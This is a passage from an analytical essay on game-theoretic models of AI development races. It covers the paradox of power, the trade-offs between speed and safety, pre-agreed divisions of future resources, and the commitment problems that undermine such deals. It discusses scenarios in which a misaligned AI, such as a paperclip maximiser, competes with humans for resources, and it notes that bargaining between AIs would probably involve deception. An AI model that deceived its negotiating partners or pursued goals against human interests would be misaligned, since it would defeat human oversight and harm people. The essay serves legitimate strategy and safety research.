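Developers rarely start with equal resources. In the arming model, the side with more resources often doesn't get better terms, although the case for racing assumes it will. If one side has 120 and the other has 80, the total is still 200, so the best replies are the same as before and both sides spend 50 on arming. The richer side puts its remaining 70 into the pot and the poorer side puts in 30. Each takes out 50, so the richer side ends up no better off than the poorer side despite starting with 50 percent more resources.

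*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) named this result. Poorer contenders have more to gain by taking than by producing, so they put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the idea in the laboratory in a later chapter with the same title.

The full paradox holds as long as the poorer side has at least a third as much as the richer one. Below that, the poorer side runs out of money before it can match its rival's spending. If the two sides start with 160 and 40, the poorer side spends all 40 and the richer side spends 49. The poorer side ends up with 49, which is more than it started with, and the richer side ends up with 61, still ahead but with most of its lead gone.

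Being good at useful work can be a handicap. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if one side's resources produce twice as much butter as the other's, it makes fewer guns, because each gun means giving up more butter, and it ends up with only 41 percent of the total being divided. A human-aligned side with many good uses for its compute, such as medicine or safety research, would be in this position against an AI that had no better use for its compute than competing.

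The paradox may not hold under several conditions. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground when conflict is decisive enough that a modest advantage in guns greatly improves the odds of winning. AI might be such a case if a small lead in compute let one developer's systems improve themselves faster than everyone else's. The lead could then grow into a decisive strategic advantage, and the poorer side's extra effort would come too late. Richer sides also arm more and win more when the parties are averse to risk or when production needs a balance of inputs. *The paradox of power revisited* models groups whose members fight one another while their group fights its neighbours. It finds the paradox inside groups but not between them, because productive groups can mobilise more. By analogy, companies within a country might fit the paradox better than countries do.

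A lead in compute is therefore worth much less than a simple count suggests if poorer rivals can concentrate on leverage and small advantages are not decisive. People who expect AI progress to speed up further AI progress have reason to think small advantages are decisive, and most of the disagreement about the value of a lead is about whether they are.

### Compute is butter as well as guns

Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for contests in which the effort does no good to outsiders. They contrast it with a contest for promotion, where employees try to outdo each other but the company benefits from their work. Buying compute for leverage looks more like the contest for promotion, because a data centre can run a hospital's software when it isn't training a stronger model, whereas a tank is no use to anyone until there is a war. The model therefore overstates what a race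 in compute would waste per unit spent.

The racers may still gain nothing from this. Suppose half of everything a side spends on leverage still counts towards the pot. Each unit spent on leverage then takes only half a unit out of the pot, so each side spends twice as much as before, which is its full 100. Total output is 200 minus half of 200, and each side again ends up with 50. The bigger race has used up all the value that the compute kept. The sides gain only when compute keeps more than half its value, because they are already spending everything they have and cannot race any harder. If it keeps 80 percent, each side ends up with 80.

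The model also assumes that the total amount of resources is fixed. In practice, compute can earn money that buys more compute, so an early investment may pay for itself even if it never improves anyone's terms in a settlement. But a developer that races hard may also lose things that revenue can't replace, such as time to test its systems.

### Could the parties skip the race?

The 2017 forum discussion of merging AIs contains an informal version of this problem. The participant defending mergers argued that if fighting a paperclip AI would destroy some amount X, it is better to merge and spend X/2 on paperclips. This X/2 is the c/2 that the share formula gives even to a side with no hope of winning. The other participant objected that such an arrangement encourages an arms race, which good intentions would not necessarily prevent. In their example, two benevolent superintelligences meet,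 and one suspects the other is a paperclip maximiser. The suspicious one spends resources protecting its power supply, which is enough to start the race.

The defender replied that the two sides could settle without racing, on terms that reflect how a race would have ended. In the arming model, suppose the sides start with 120 and 80, and both know that a race would leave them with 50 each. If they settle beforehand, they have 200 to divide, which is 100 more than they would have after a race. Splitting that saving equally gives each side 50 on top of the 50 it would have had, for a total of 100. The richer side gives up 20 this way, whereas it would have lost 70 in a race.

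*Preemptive Offers versus Counter Offers with Investments in Fallback Positions* (Aköz, Anbarcı and Rong, 2018) gives this reply some formal support. Its main example is a professor who can spend time courting other universities to get a better offer from her own. Suppose she could already get a job worth 30 elsewhere, and could raise that to 50 with effort that costs her 8. Her dean can wait and match the 50, or offer her 42 straight away. Taking 42 without the effort leaves her just as well off, so she accepts, and the dean saves 8. When the dean knows all these figures, the early offer is always best for him, and the professor never makes the effort.

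An early offer may stop working if the dean cannot tell how attractive the professor is to other universities. The offer might be far too generous, so when seeking outside offers takes little effort and the dean is very unsure, the dean can do better by waiting to see what the professor brings back. The professor then makes the effort, and the two of them lose the resources spent on it. This is discouraging for AI developers, since they know little about each other's unreleased models.

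Full information does not prevent wasteful investment if the talks come too late. In *Strategic Investments in Bargaining Positions with a Fixed Surplus* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three economists, the dean can make an offer only after the professor has invested, and the professor invests even when the dean has full information. When the dean gets only a noisy signal, a professor with weak prospects invests only to look stronger than she is, and talks with a strong professor can fail because the dean mistakes her for a weak one. Total waste is lower when the signal is very precise but imperfect than when the dean has full information, because the weak professor hardly needs to invest in the first case.

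The deal also has to last. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second period to a version of the model with a fixed prize. The two sides can divide what they have today, but they cannot bind themselves not to arm tomorrow. War destroys resources, but it eliminates the loser, so the winner never has to arm again. If the sides are evenly matched and care about both periods equally, they prefer war whenever it would destroy less than 20 percent of the resources. The inability to commit can therefore cause war even when neither side has secrets. A merger would remove the motive, since the merged systems would no longer need to arm against each other, but this helps only parties that are already able to merge.

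So the defender's reply works only if the parties talk before they build, agree on what a race would lead to, and can enforce a promise not to race. Two mature superintelligences might manage this, although the defender conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem and would probably involve deception. Others in the discussion pointed out that a weaker side could drag out the talks while it gained strength, and that a side with a secret advantage would lose some of it just by admitting it exists.

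Human developers are much further from meeting these conditions. They don't agree on whether AIs will ever merge, let alone on how much leverage a given amount of compute would provide if they did. A rival can see a new data centre but not the algorithms that run in it, and cannot tell whether the owner built it to serve customers or to gain leverage. No court can enforce an agreement between two great powers about how much compute they will build.

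If a developer holds back while a rival keeps building, the rival would have the compute by the time their finished AIs negotiate a settlement. Unless it had committed in advance to settle on the terms that a race would have produced, the rival would have little reason to make concessions for compute that the developer could have built but didn't.

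## What racing does to safety: models of the trade-off between speed and care

The leverage a developer gains by racing helps humans only if its AI is aligned, and haste can make that less likely. Let a be the probability that the developer's AI is aligned, meaning that it serves human interests. If an aligned AI would secure a share s of future resources for humans and a misaligned one would secure nothing for them, humans' expected share is a × s. Racing increases that expected share only if it raises s by a larger factor than it lowers a.

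### A break-even test

In the earlier example, racing raised the human share from 0.34 to 0.42. Suppose *a* would be 0.80 without racing. Holding back then gives humans an expected share of 0.80 × 0.34 = 0.272. To match that by racing, they need *a* to be at least 0.272 / 0.42, or about 0.65, so racing reduces their expected share if haste lowers *a* by more than about 15 percentage points.

That calculation assumes that value is proportional to the share of resources. On Forethought's logarithmic scale, a share of 0.34 is worth 3.53, a share of 0.42 is worth 3.62, and a failure that leaves humans with one unit is worth nothing. The break-even value of *a* rises to 0.78, so racing is the worse choice if it lowers *a* by more than about two percentage points.

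| Share from holding back | Share from racing | Break-even a, linear values | Break-even a, logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 (rival mirrors fully) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These figures are only illustrative. They also hold the shares fixed, although a side with logarithmic values would bargain less well. Even so, they show that the acceptable fall in a depends heavily on what humans would get if the developer held back. Even people who care mainly about survival could accept a 20-point fall if holding back would leave humans with almost nothing, but they should accept hardly any if it would leave humans with a third of everything. If the rival matches the whole build-up, s does not change, so any loss of alignment brings no benefit.

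The test leaves out the rival's own safety. A rival that speeds up in response may also build a dangerous AI, which could leave nothing to divide. The main formal models of AI races treat disaster as a loss that all the racers share, and researchers use them to study how much competition reduces safety.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

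A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Taking slightly fewer precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. Each team cuts its precautions until the two effects balance. When no team knows any capability, even its own, the safety level settles at the maximum capability divided by e times the number of teams, or at 1 if that is smaller. The formulas for all three information cases give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

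| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When skill hardly matters, no team takes any precautions.

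The result about enmity is a problem for developers of human-aligned AI. Their best reason to race is that losing might leave humans with nothing. A developer that believes this about a rival's victory has an enmity close to 1, so it also has the strongest motive to cut corners on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They too find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always brings powerful AI sooner, but it raises or lowers the risk depending on which side of that critical size the market is on.

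### The danger of a hostile laggard

A human-aligned side that gets ahead also has to consider what its trailing rival will do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a risky technology advances randomly through three levels. The technology is safe at the third level. Before that, each state can wait and learn, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, which is less than 1.

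Under a range of conditions, the laggard's behaviour depends on enmity multiplied by how well its inferior technology works. If this product is small, the laggard waits, and catching up increases the danger. If it is large, the laggard gambles on technology it barely understands, and catching up reduces the danger because the laggard can then get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which level runners have less reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

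So the human-aligned side could increase the total danger by opening up a lead, even if it took every precaution itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also suggests that falling behind leads to less safe development. The human-aligned side might itself take fewer precautions when ahead, since a leader that expects its rival to gamble has a reason to deploy early and end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

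Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can raise the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, where e is 0.3, both states can settle on not using the most powerful version before they have mastered the technology if it has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to below about 17 percent, both states use it at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Much larger improvements do reduce the danger. These results describe the least risky equilibrium in each case, so rivals that failed to coordinate on it could do worse.

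### How speed uses up the time for safety research

Racing can lower safety even if no lab drops any precautions, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control each new system. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces the danger at every later level of capability, so a lab that reaches the same capability sooner arrives with less of this knowledge. In Gan's main example, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

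The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 percent. The labs move faster when they race because each considers only a third of the danger its speed adds, while keeping the whole benefit of arriving early and improving its odds of winning the commercial prize. With two labs, the race takes about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four, it takes less than 15 months and the risk is 81 percent.

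Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half of their compute on capability research. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs face such odds, but it estimates how much a slower pace could help if those inputs were right. Gan also ran a version in which racing carries a 25 percent risk, and the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

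Gan interprets the danger as misalignment, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe can be used as *a* in the break-even test. In the milder version, if racing raises humans' share from 0.34 to 0.42, it gives them 0.75 × 0.42 = 0.315, while the common rule gives them 0.96 × 0.34, or about 0.33. Racing is slightly worse even on the generous assumption that it improves the human side's terms while every lab is racing. In the version with a 75 percent risk, racing gives humans about 0.11 and the common rule gives them about 0.32.

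No single developer can impose a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to the rule's pace on its own, the other two cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, only about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. If racing would have won the human-aligned side a share of 0.42, slowing down alone is better for humans as long as their share stays above about 0.24. But a lab that followed the rule would spend only 0.06 percent of its compute on capability research, so its share could easily fall below 0.24.

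More safety research reduces risk less than one might expect if labs can still choose their own speed. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the labs shift the rest of their compute from serving customers to capability research. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same share of compute for safety.

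Delay is not always safer. In Gan's model, training stronger systems creates risk, and so does each month that a capable system is in use. If safety research produced nothing useful, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the second risk. The argument that racing lowers a therefore depends on researchers being able to use extra time well.

Competition can also delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI prematurely, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to let a rival experiment first and learn from the results. A rush to deploy is therefore less certain in consumer markets than in a contest for control of the future, where waiting for a rival to go first could mean losing.

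### Whether shared danger stops a race

Self-interest might be enough to stop a race that could destroy everyone in it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* about states competing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and then examine what else must be true if that is so.

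A system could give one state such an advantage only if it improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene in time. But rapid improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and losing control of a system stronger than any army would be catastrophic. So alignment is likely to be hardest under the same conditions that make a small lead in compute most valuable. If the human-aligned side assumes a large gain in s from explosive progress, it can't also assume the a it would have had with gradual progress.

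Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses these last two payoffs, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

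They also describe a case in which a state races anyway. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It regards a Chinese victory as being as bad as human extinction, which amounts to an enmity of 1, so it builds. The choice depends on that judgement. If the United States cared only about avoiding extinction, and China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, building would carry a 10 percent risk and holding back a 2 percent risk.

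Other models disagree about how much a shared danger restrains competitors. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that when coming second is bad enough, players race as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be. This could happen if, for example, a player is certain that the rival will deploy regardless. The player then faces the catastrophe either way, so its size doesn't affect the decision.

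*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how both views can be right. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

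In one example from this middle range, a firm with a slight lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then match its slower pace, slowing down is more profitable. If the rival never slows, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, measured against its initial profits. The loss from slowing down is under 2 percent, but enough to keep a profit-maximising firm in the race. A firm that also counted the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

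The models also have conflicting implications for openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine firms that must decide when to stop for good. The race ends if each firm immediately sees when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the profits from going further. Both may race until disaster is certain if they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each has too little trust that its rival is rational.

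The two models differ in what rivals learn about each other. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make a single choice, and learning that a rival is close behind gives them a reason to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped and can respond by stopping too. A developer that wants to slow a race therefore has more reason to reveal that it has slowed down than to reveal how strong its models are. Even this openness can backfire, because a firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

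### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of racing can reply that a careful developer should get ahead so that it can slow down when the danger is greatest. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this reply some support. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would need a safety level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to lower its safety level to overtake. If enmity were 1, the second team would get nothing from the leader's success, and the leader could not raise its safety level above 0.3 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

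In this model, compute that widens the lead raises a, provided the leader did not get it by cutting corners. This is the best case for racing in the formal literature, but it holds only if rivals do not match the build-up. If they do, the lead stays the same and safety does not improve.

The leader must also be willing to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader pauses only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it keeps racing, because pausing would sacrifice growth while its existing systems remained dangerous. The leader might therefore refuse to slow down when safety is most neglected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as a policy of avoiding rules or voluntary slowdowns in one's own development. A developer with this policy would have to reverse it at the right moment, with a rival close behind.

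The leader could use its lead to take more care only if rivals left that lead intact, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that they would. They argue that a state may steal the leader's models or attack its data centres if it expects to lose. A state that expects to win may do neither, but only because the race is so close that the leader has no margin for safety. The frustrated laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* are another obstacle, because the leader's caution gives them more time to take risks.

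A developer could also put its extra compute into safety research instead of using it to gain time. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling the share of compute that goes to safety makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. Compute could help more under other assumptions, for instance if AI systems did most of the safety research.

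A developer that plans to bargain can't use the same lead for both safety and leverage. If it slows down to make its AI safer, its rival catches up and its terms get worse. Suppose racing raises its share from 0.34 to 0.42, and it then slows down until it has given up half of that gain, which leaves 0.38. With linear values, racing was worthwhile only if a ends up above 0.72. If it gives up the whole gain, a has to end up above 0.80, its value without racing. That could happen if researchers learn more from studying advanced systems than early ones. Gan's calibration assumes that they learn the same amount each month at every level of capability, and in that case the developer could have taken the time earlier, when its systems were less dangerous.

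## Agreeing on shares before anyone has won

Rivals could slow down for safety with less to lose if they agreed how to divide future resources before any of them knew who would win. As long as the agreement held, nobody would lose much by coming second. Forethought argues for such a deal between the United States and China in the 2026 essay that introduced the logarithmic scale used above.

### What an early deal is worth

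Without a deal, one of the two powers gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other keeps 1. On the base-10 logarithmic scale, a power with probability p of winning expects a value of 4p, so it will accept any deal that guarantees it more than 10^(4p) units. At even odds, that threshold is 100 units for each power, or 200 in total, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 for them to divide.

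| Stronger power's chance of winning | Its minimum | Weaker power's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Unless one power is certain to win, both prefer some deal to the gamble. But if the stronger power has a 99 percent chance of winning, the weaker one can get at most about 9 percent of the resources. Both prefer an even split to the gamble when each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning.

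On average, the surplus also shrinks as time passes. If both powers are rational and have the same information, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, because they would already have adjusted for any change they expected. The odds will still move as news comes in. A move towards certainty removes more surplus than an equal move towards even odds adds, so uncertainty about the direction lowers the average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the surplus is a concave function of p. Suppose the stronger power has an 80 percent chance of winning, and news will soon move it to 70 or 90 percent, which are equally likely. The surplus is 8,409 now and will be either 9,353 or 6,016 later, an average of 7,685.

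The leader may want to wait anyway. Suppose the powers will split the surplus evenly whenever they make a deal. In the same example, the leader would get 5,789 units today and either 5,308 or 6,989 after the news, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. Waiting is worth only 3,759 units to the weaker power, which would get 4,211 today. It can therefore offer the leader 6,150 units now and keep 3,850, which both prefer to waiting. Forethought argues that the weaker side can always get the leader to agree early by offering it a larger share like this, because the extra units come out of surplus that delay would have destroyed.

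A human-aligned side that could get an even deal now would gain little by racing first. If racing raised its chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent and it then split the surplus evenly, it would get 6,989 units instead of 5,000, an improvement of about 4 percent on the logarithmic scale. Racing would be the worse choice if haste lowered the chance that its AI was aligned from 80 percent to below about 77 percent.

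### Testing the assumptions

In the model, both sides agree on the odds. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explains how private information can prevent such agreement. Before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, one of his examples, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies but could not use it to win concessions. The Russians would not have believed claims of strength alone, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

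In Forethought's model, a deal remains possible even with a surprising amount of overconfidence. If one side thinks it has a 99 percent chance of winning and the other thinks the odds are even, their minimums add up to 9,220 units, which leaves 780 to share. If each side thinks it has a 90 percent chance, 2,038 units remain. A deal becomes impossible only when the minimums add up to more than 10,000. That happens if both sides are more than about 92 percent confident, or if one is 99 percent confident and the other 80 percent. With linear values and a contest that destroys nothing, any overconfidence would prevent a deal, because the two sides would together demand more than exists.

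The model depends heavily on both sides being averse to risk. That assumption may be reasonable for governments, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value resources linearly. At even odds, such an AI would demand at least half of everything. A human-aligned side with logarithmic values would still accept anything above 100 units, so the surplus would be about 4,900, and humans could get at most half of the total. They would probably get far less, since the Nash solution gives them only about 14 percent. Early talks would still help because the surplus remains concave, but the best time for them would be different. The surplus peaks at about 6,500 units when the AI has roughly a 24 percent chance of winning, so humans would do best to negotiate while they were clearly ahead.

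If both sides have linear values, they gain from a deal only what conflict would have destroyed. If conflict would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the surplus is 2,000 units whatever each side's odds of winning. Waiting doesn't reduce that surplus until somebody starts the conflict, so the argument for hurrying to make a deal no longer holds.

Forethought also assumes that one side will win outright if there is no deal. If there is instead a 50 percent chance that neither wins and each keeps half of the resources, and each side is equally likely to win otherwise, then each side's minimum rises from 100 to 707 units and the surplus falls to about 8,590. If the chance of no winner is 90 percent, the surplus is about 3,240, so the deal is still worthwhile but much less urgent. On the other hand, the model leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of its AI and both powers end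 up with nothing. An agreement that let both slow down would reduce that danger, which makes the deal more valuable than the table shows.

Control of the most powerful AI might be impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that parties can still avoid fighting over an indivisible prize by drawing lots. If the odds are even and war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, each side can expect 0.40 of it from fighting and 0.50 from a lottery. The loser would have to accept the result, however. And in Forethought's model, two powers with logarithmic values gain nothing from a lottery, because a fair draw for everything is worth the same 100 units as the race. They need resources they can share.

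Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would sign them before they were wise enough to know what they were giving up. It suggests that the parties could let a later, trusted AI model void a deal if the model judged that they had reasoned badly when they signed. That would protect people from bad terms, but it would also give a side that regretted the deal a way to escape it.

### Why the winner might not pay

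Suppose the two powers agree to take 5,000 units each, and one of them then gains a decisive strategic advantage. It can now take everything, and neither sanctions nor a damaged reputation can stop it. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a country that developed superintelligence on its own would more likely than not gain such an advantage. The other power can foresee this, so it might attack first, even if it would have been happy to share the benefits under an agreement it could trust.

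This is the commitment problem, which a large shift in strength can turn into war. Suppose two equally strong sides share an income of 1 each year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it and give the winner the rest. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year from fighting now. But side 1 is growing, and next year it will have a 90 percent chance of winning. It can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from fighting, so it will not accept less, whatever it has promised, and side 2 will be left with 0.28. Side 1 could offer side 2 the entire first year's income, but if side 2 cares enough about the future, that will not make up for getting only 0.28 every year afterward. So side 2 attacks now, although both sides would have preferred a lasting even split.

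If side 1's chance were going to rise only to 70 percent, side 2 could count on 0.44 a year and would keep the peace. More generally, Powell finds that when both sides are patient, war follows if Δ(1 − c) > c, where Δ is the increase in the growing side's chance of winning and c is the fraction a war would destroy. If c is 0.2, war follows when the increase exceeds 25 percentage points. A sudden jump from even odds to certain victory would lead to war unless the war would destroy at least a third of everything.

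A human-aligned developer that races in view of its rivals puts itself in side 1's position. The faster its chance of winning is about to rise, the less its promises to share can reassure rivals, and the more reason they have to act while they still can. The developer's good intentions don't solve this problem unless rivals can verify them.

Conceding some compute could create the same difficulty, because compute is a source of strength as well as part of the prize, and the recipient could use it to demand more. Powell discusses this difficulty in disputes over territory that is a source of military power, citing Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. In a model by Fearon that Powell describes, a series of such concessions does not lead to war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession makes the recipient much stronger.

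### Ways to make a deal hold

The first remedy Forethought considers relies on gradual change. The powers would grow in proportion, inspect each other's resources, and retaliate against small violations before they became large ones, as the parties to nuclear arms treaties tried to do. For this to work, each power must be able to see what the other has, both must care about the future, and no single violation can be decisive.

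That last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings normally support cooperation because the victim of a betrayal can retaliate later, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't. If a secret algorithmic advance could take a power from parity to dominance in a few weeks, inspectors who counted chips would notice too late. Forethought suggests that each side might give the other a way to disable its AI, so that neither could break away without first building a much larger lead. However, a third party could also exploit this mechanism, or an accident could trigger it.

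The powers could also agree in stages, perhaps starting with a deal that covers only resources that will be useful within 20 years. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. A time limit reduces the risk of being stuck with bad terms, but if one side is stronger when talks resume, the new terms will favor it. Both sides know this, so they have a reason to race to get stronger as the date approaches, and the original deal could collapse before it expires. According to the arming models, this race could use up much of what the first deal saved. Staged deals are therefore better suited to resources that don't affect the balance of power than to compute.

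Self-binding systems would address the commitment problem directly. Each side could put an AI in charge of retaliation and program it to retaliate even when doing so no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" was a crude nuclear version, and Forethought thinks an AI could match its response to the size of the violation. A side could also install a system that damaged its own assets if it broke the agreement. In the model, a power that could safely seize everything would gain 5,000 units by abandoning an even split, so the system would have to threaten to destroy at least half of the 10,000 units that power would then hold. A system that destructive would be dangerous if it mistook an accident for a violation. The other side would also need to confirm that the system would act against its owner, which is as hard as verifying any other AI.

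A more ambitious remedy is for both powers to build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military run by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. A human-run enforcer strong enough to discipline great powers would also be the most valuable thing to capture. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AIs could avoid this problem because their motives might be tamper-proof and easy to check. At present nobody can reliably check the motives of a powerful AI, so this remedy depends on researchers first solving much of the alignment problem. Otherwise, the two powers would give a possibly misaligned system more force than either of them has.

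Forethought also considers a gradual path in which the powers merge overlapping functions until each depends on the other, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these measures could enforce such a large deal, but is more hopeful than not. That hope seems most reasonable if AI progress is gradual and visible. But a small lead is also worth least under those conditions, so deals are easiest to enforce when there is the least temptation to race.

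### Compatible systems or one joint system

Developers could reduce the risk of conflict between their AIs without agreeing on a full division of the future. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes two ways to do this. Developers can build separate systems with compatible approaches to bargaining, or they can build a single system together.

Either is needed because capable, well-informed AIs could still fail to agree. Torges illustrates this with the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but one prefers Stravinsky and the other Bach. Suppose Stravinsky together is worth 4 to the first person and 1 to the second, Bach together is worth 2 to each, and going to different concerts is worth nothing. Stravinsky gives the larger total and Bach the fairer result, so each person can defend their favourite on principle. If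 they choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then go to different concerts five times out of nine, and each does worse on average than if they had gone together to the concert that person likes less.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem, because both players already understand the game perfectly. Two AIs could try to agree on a rule for choosing between fair outcomes, but any rule would favour one of them, so they would face the same dispute again. They could also have different prior beliefs, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff. Torges thinks these mismatches are more likely when developers train their systems separately, since each AI learns to deal with the kinds of partners it meets in training.

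The order of moves also matters. If one person has visibly gone to the Bach concert, the other will follow. Similarly, a developer that is clearly ahead could set the standard and let others adapt, whereas in a close race everyone might commit to a design before seeing anyone else's. A large lead would make coordination easier, but Torges notes that the leader might then have a decisive strategic advantage and no need to coordinate. Requiring each new system to be tested against existing ones would also make coordination easier, because later developers would adapt to the first, but it would give developers another reason to rush.

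Torges gives several reasons why today's developers might bargain more easily than the AIs that succeed them:

- Developers know little about which arrangement would favour them in the long run, but they can be fairly sure that avoiding a catastrophic conflict is good. The choice then looks more like deciding which side of the road to drive on than choosing between Bach and Stravinsky.
- Most people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and care less than proportionally about very large quantities. Both tendencies make safety more attractive than a bigger share.
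- Negotiators who can't see the full range of possible deals tend to look for anything that works for both sides. Those who can see it are more likely to dig in over the version that suits them best.

Like Forethought's argument, this one relies on uncertainty to make agreement easier, and it has the same weakness. Uncertainty helps when both sides share it, but a developer with a secret breakthrough knows its prospects are better than its rival thinks, and may refuse terms that would have suited both a month earlier.

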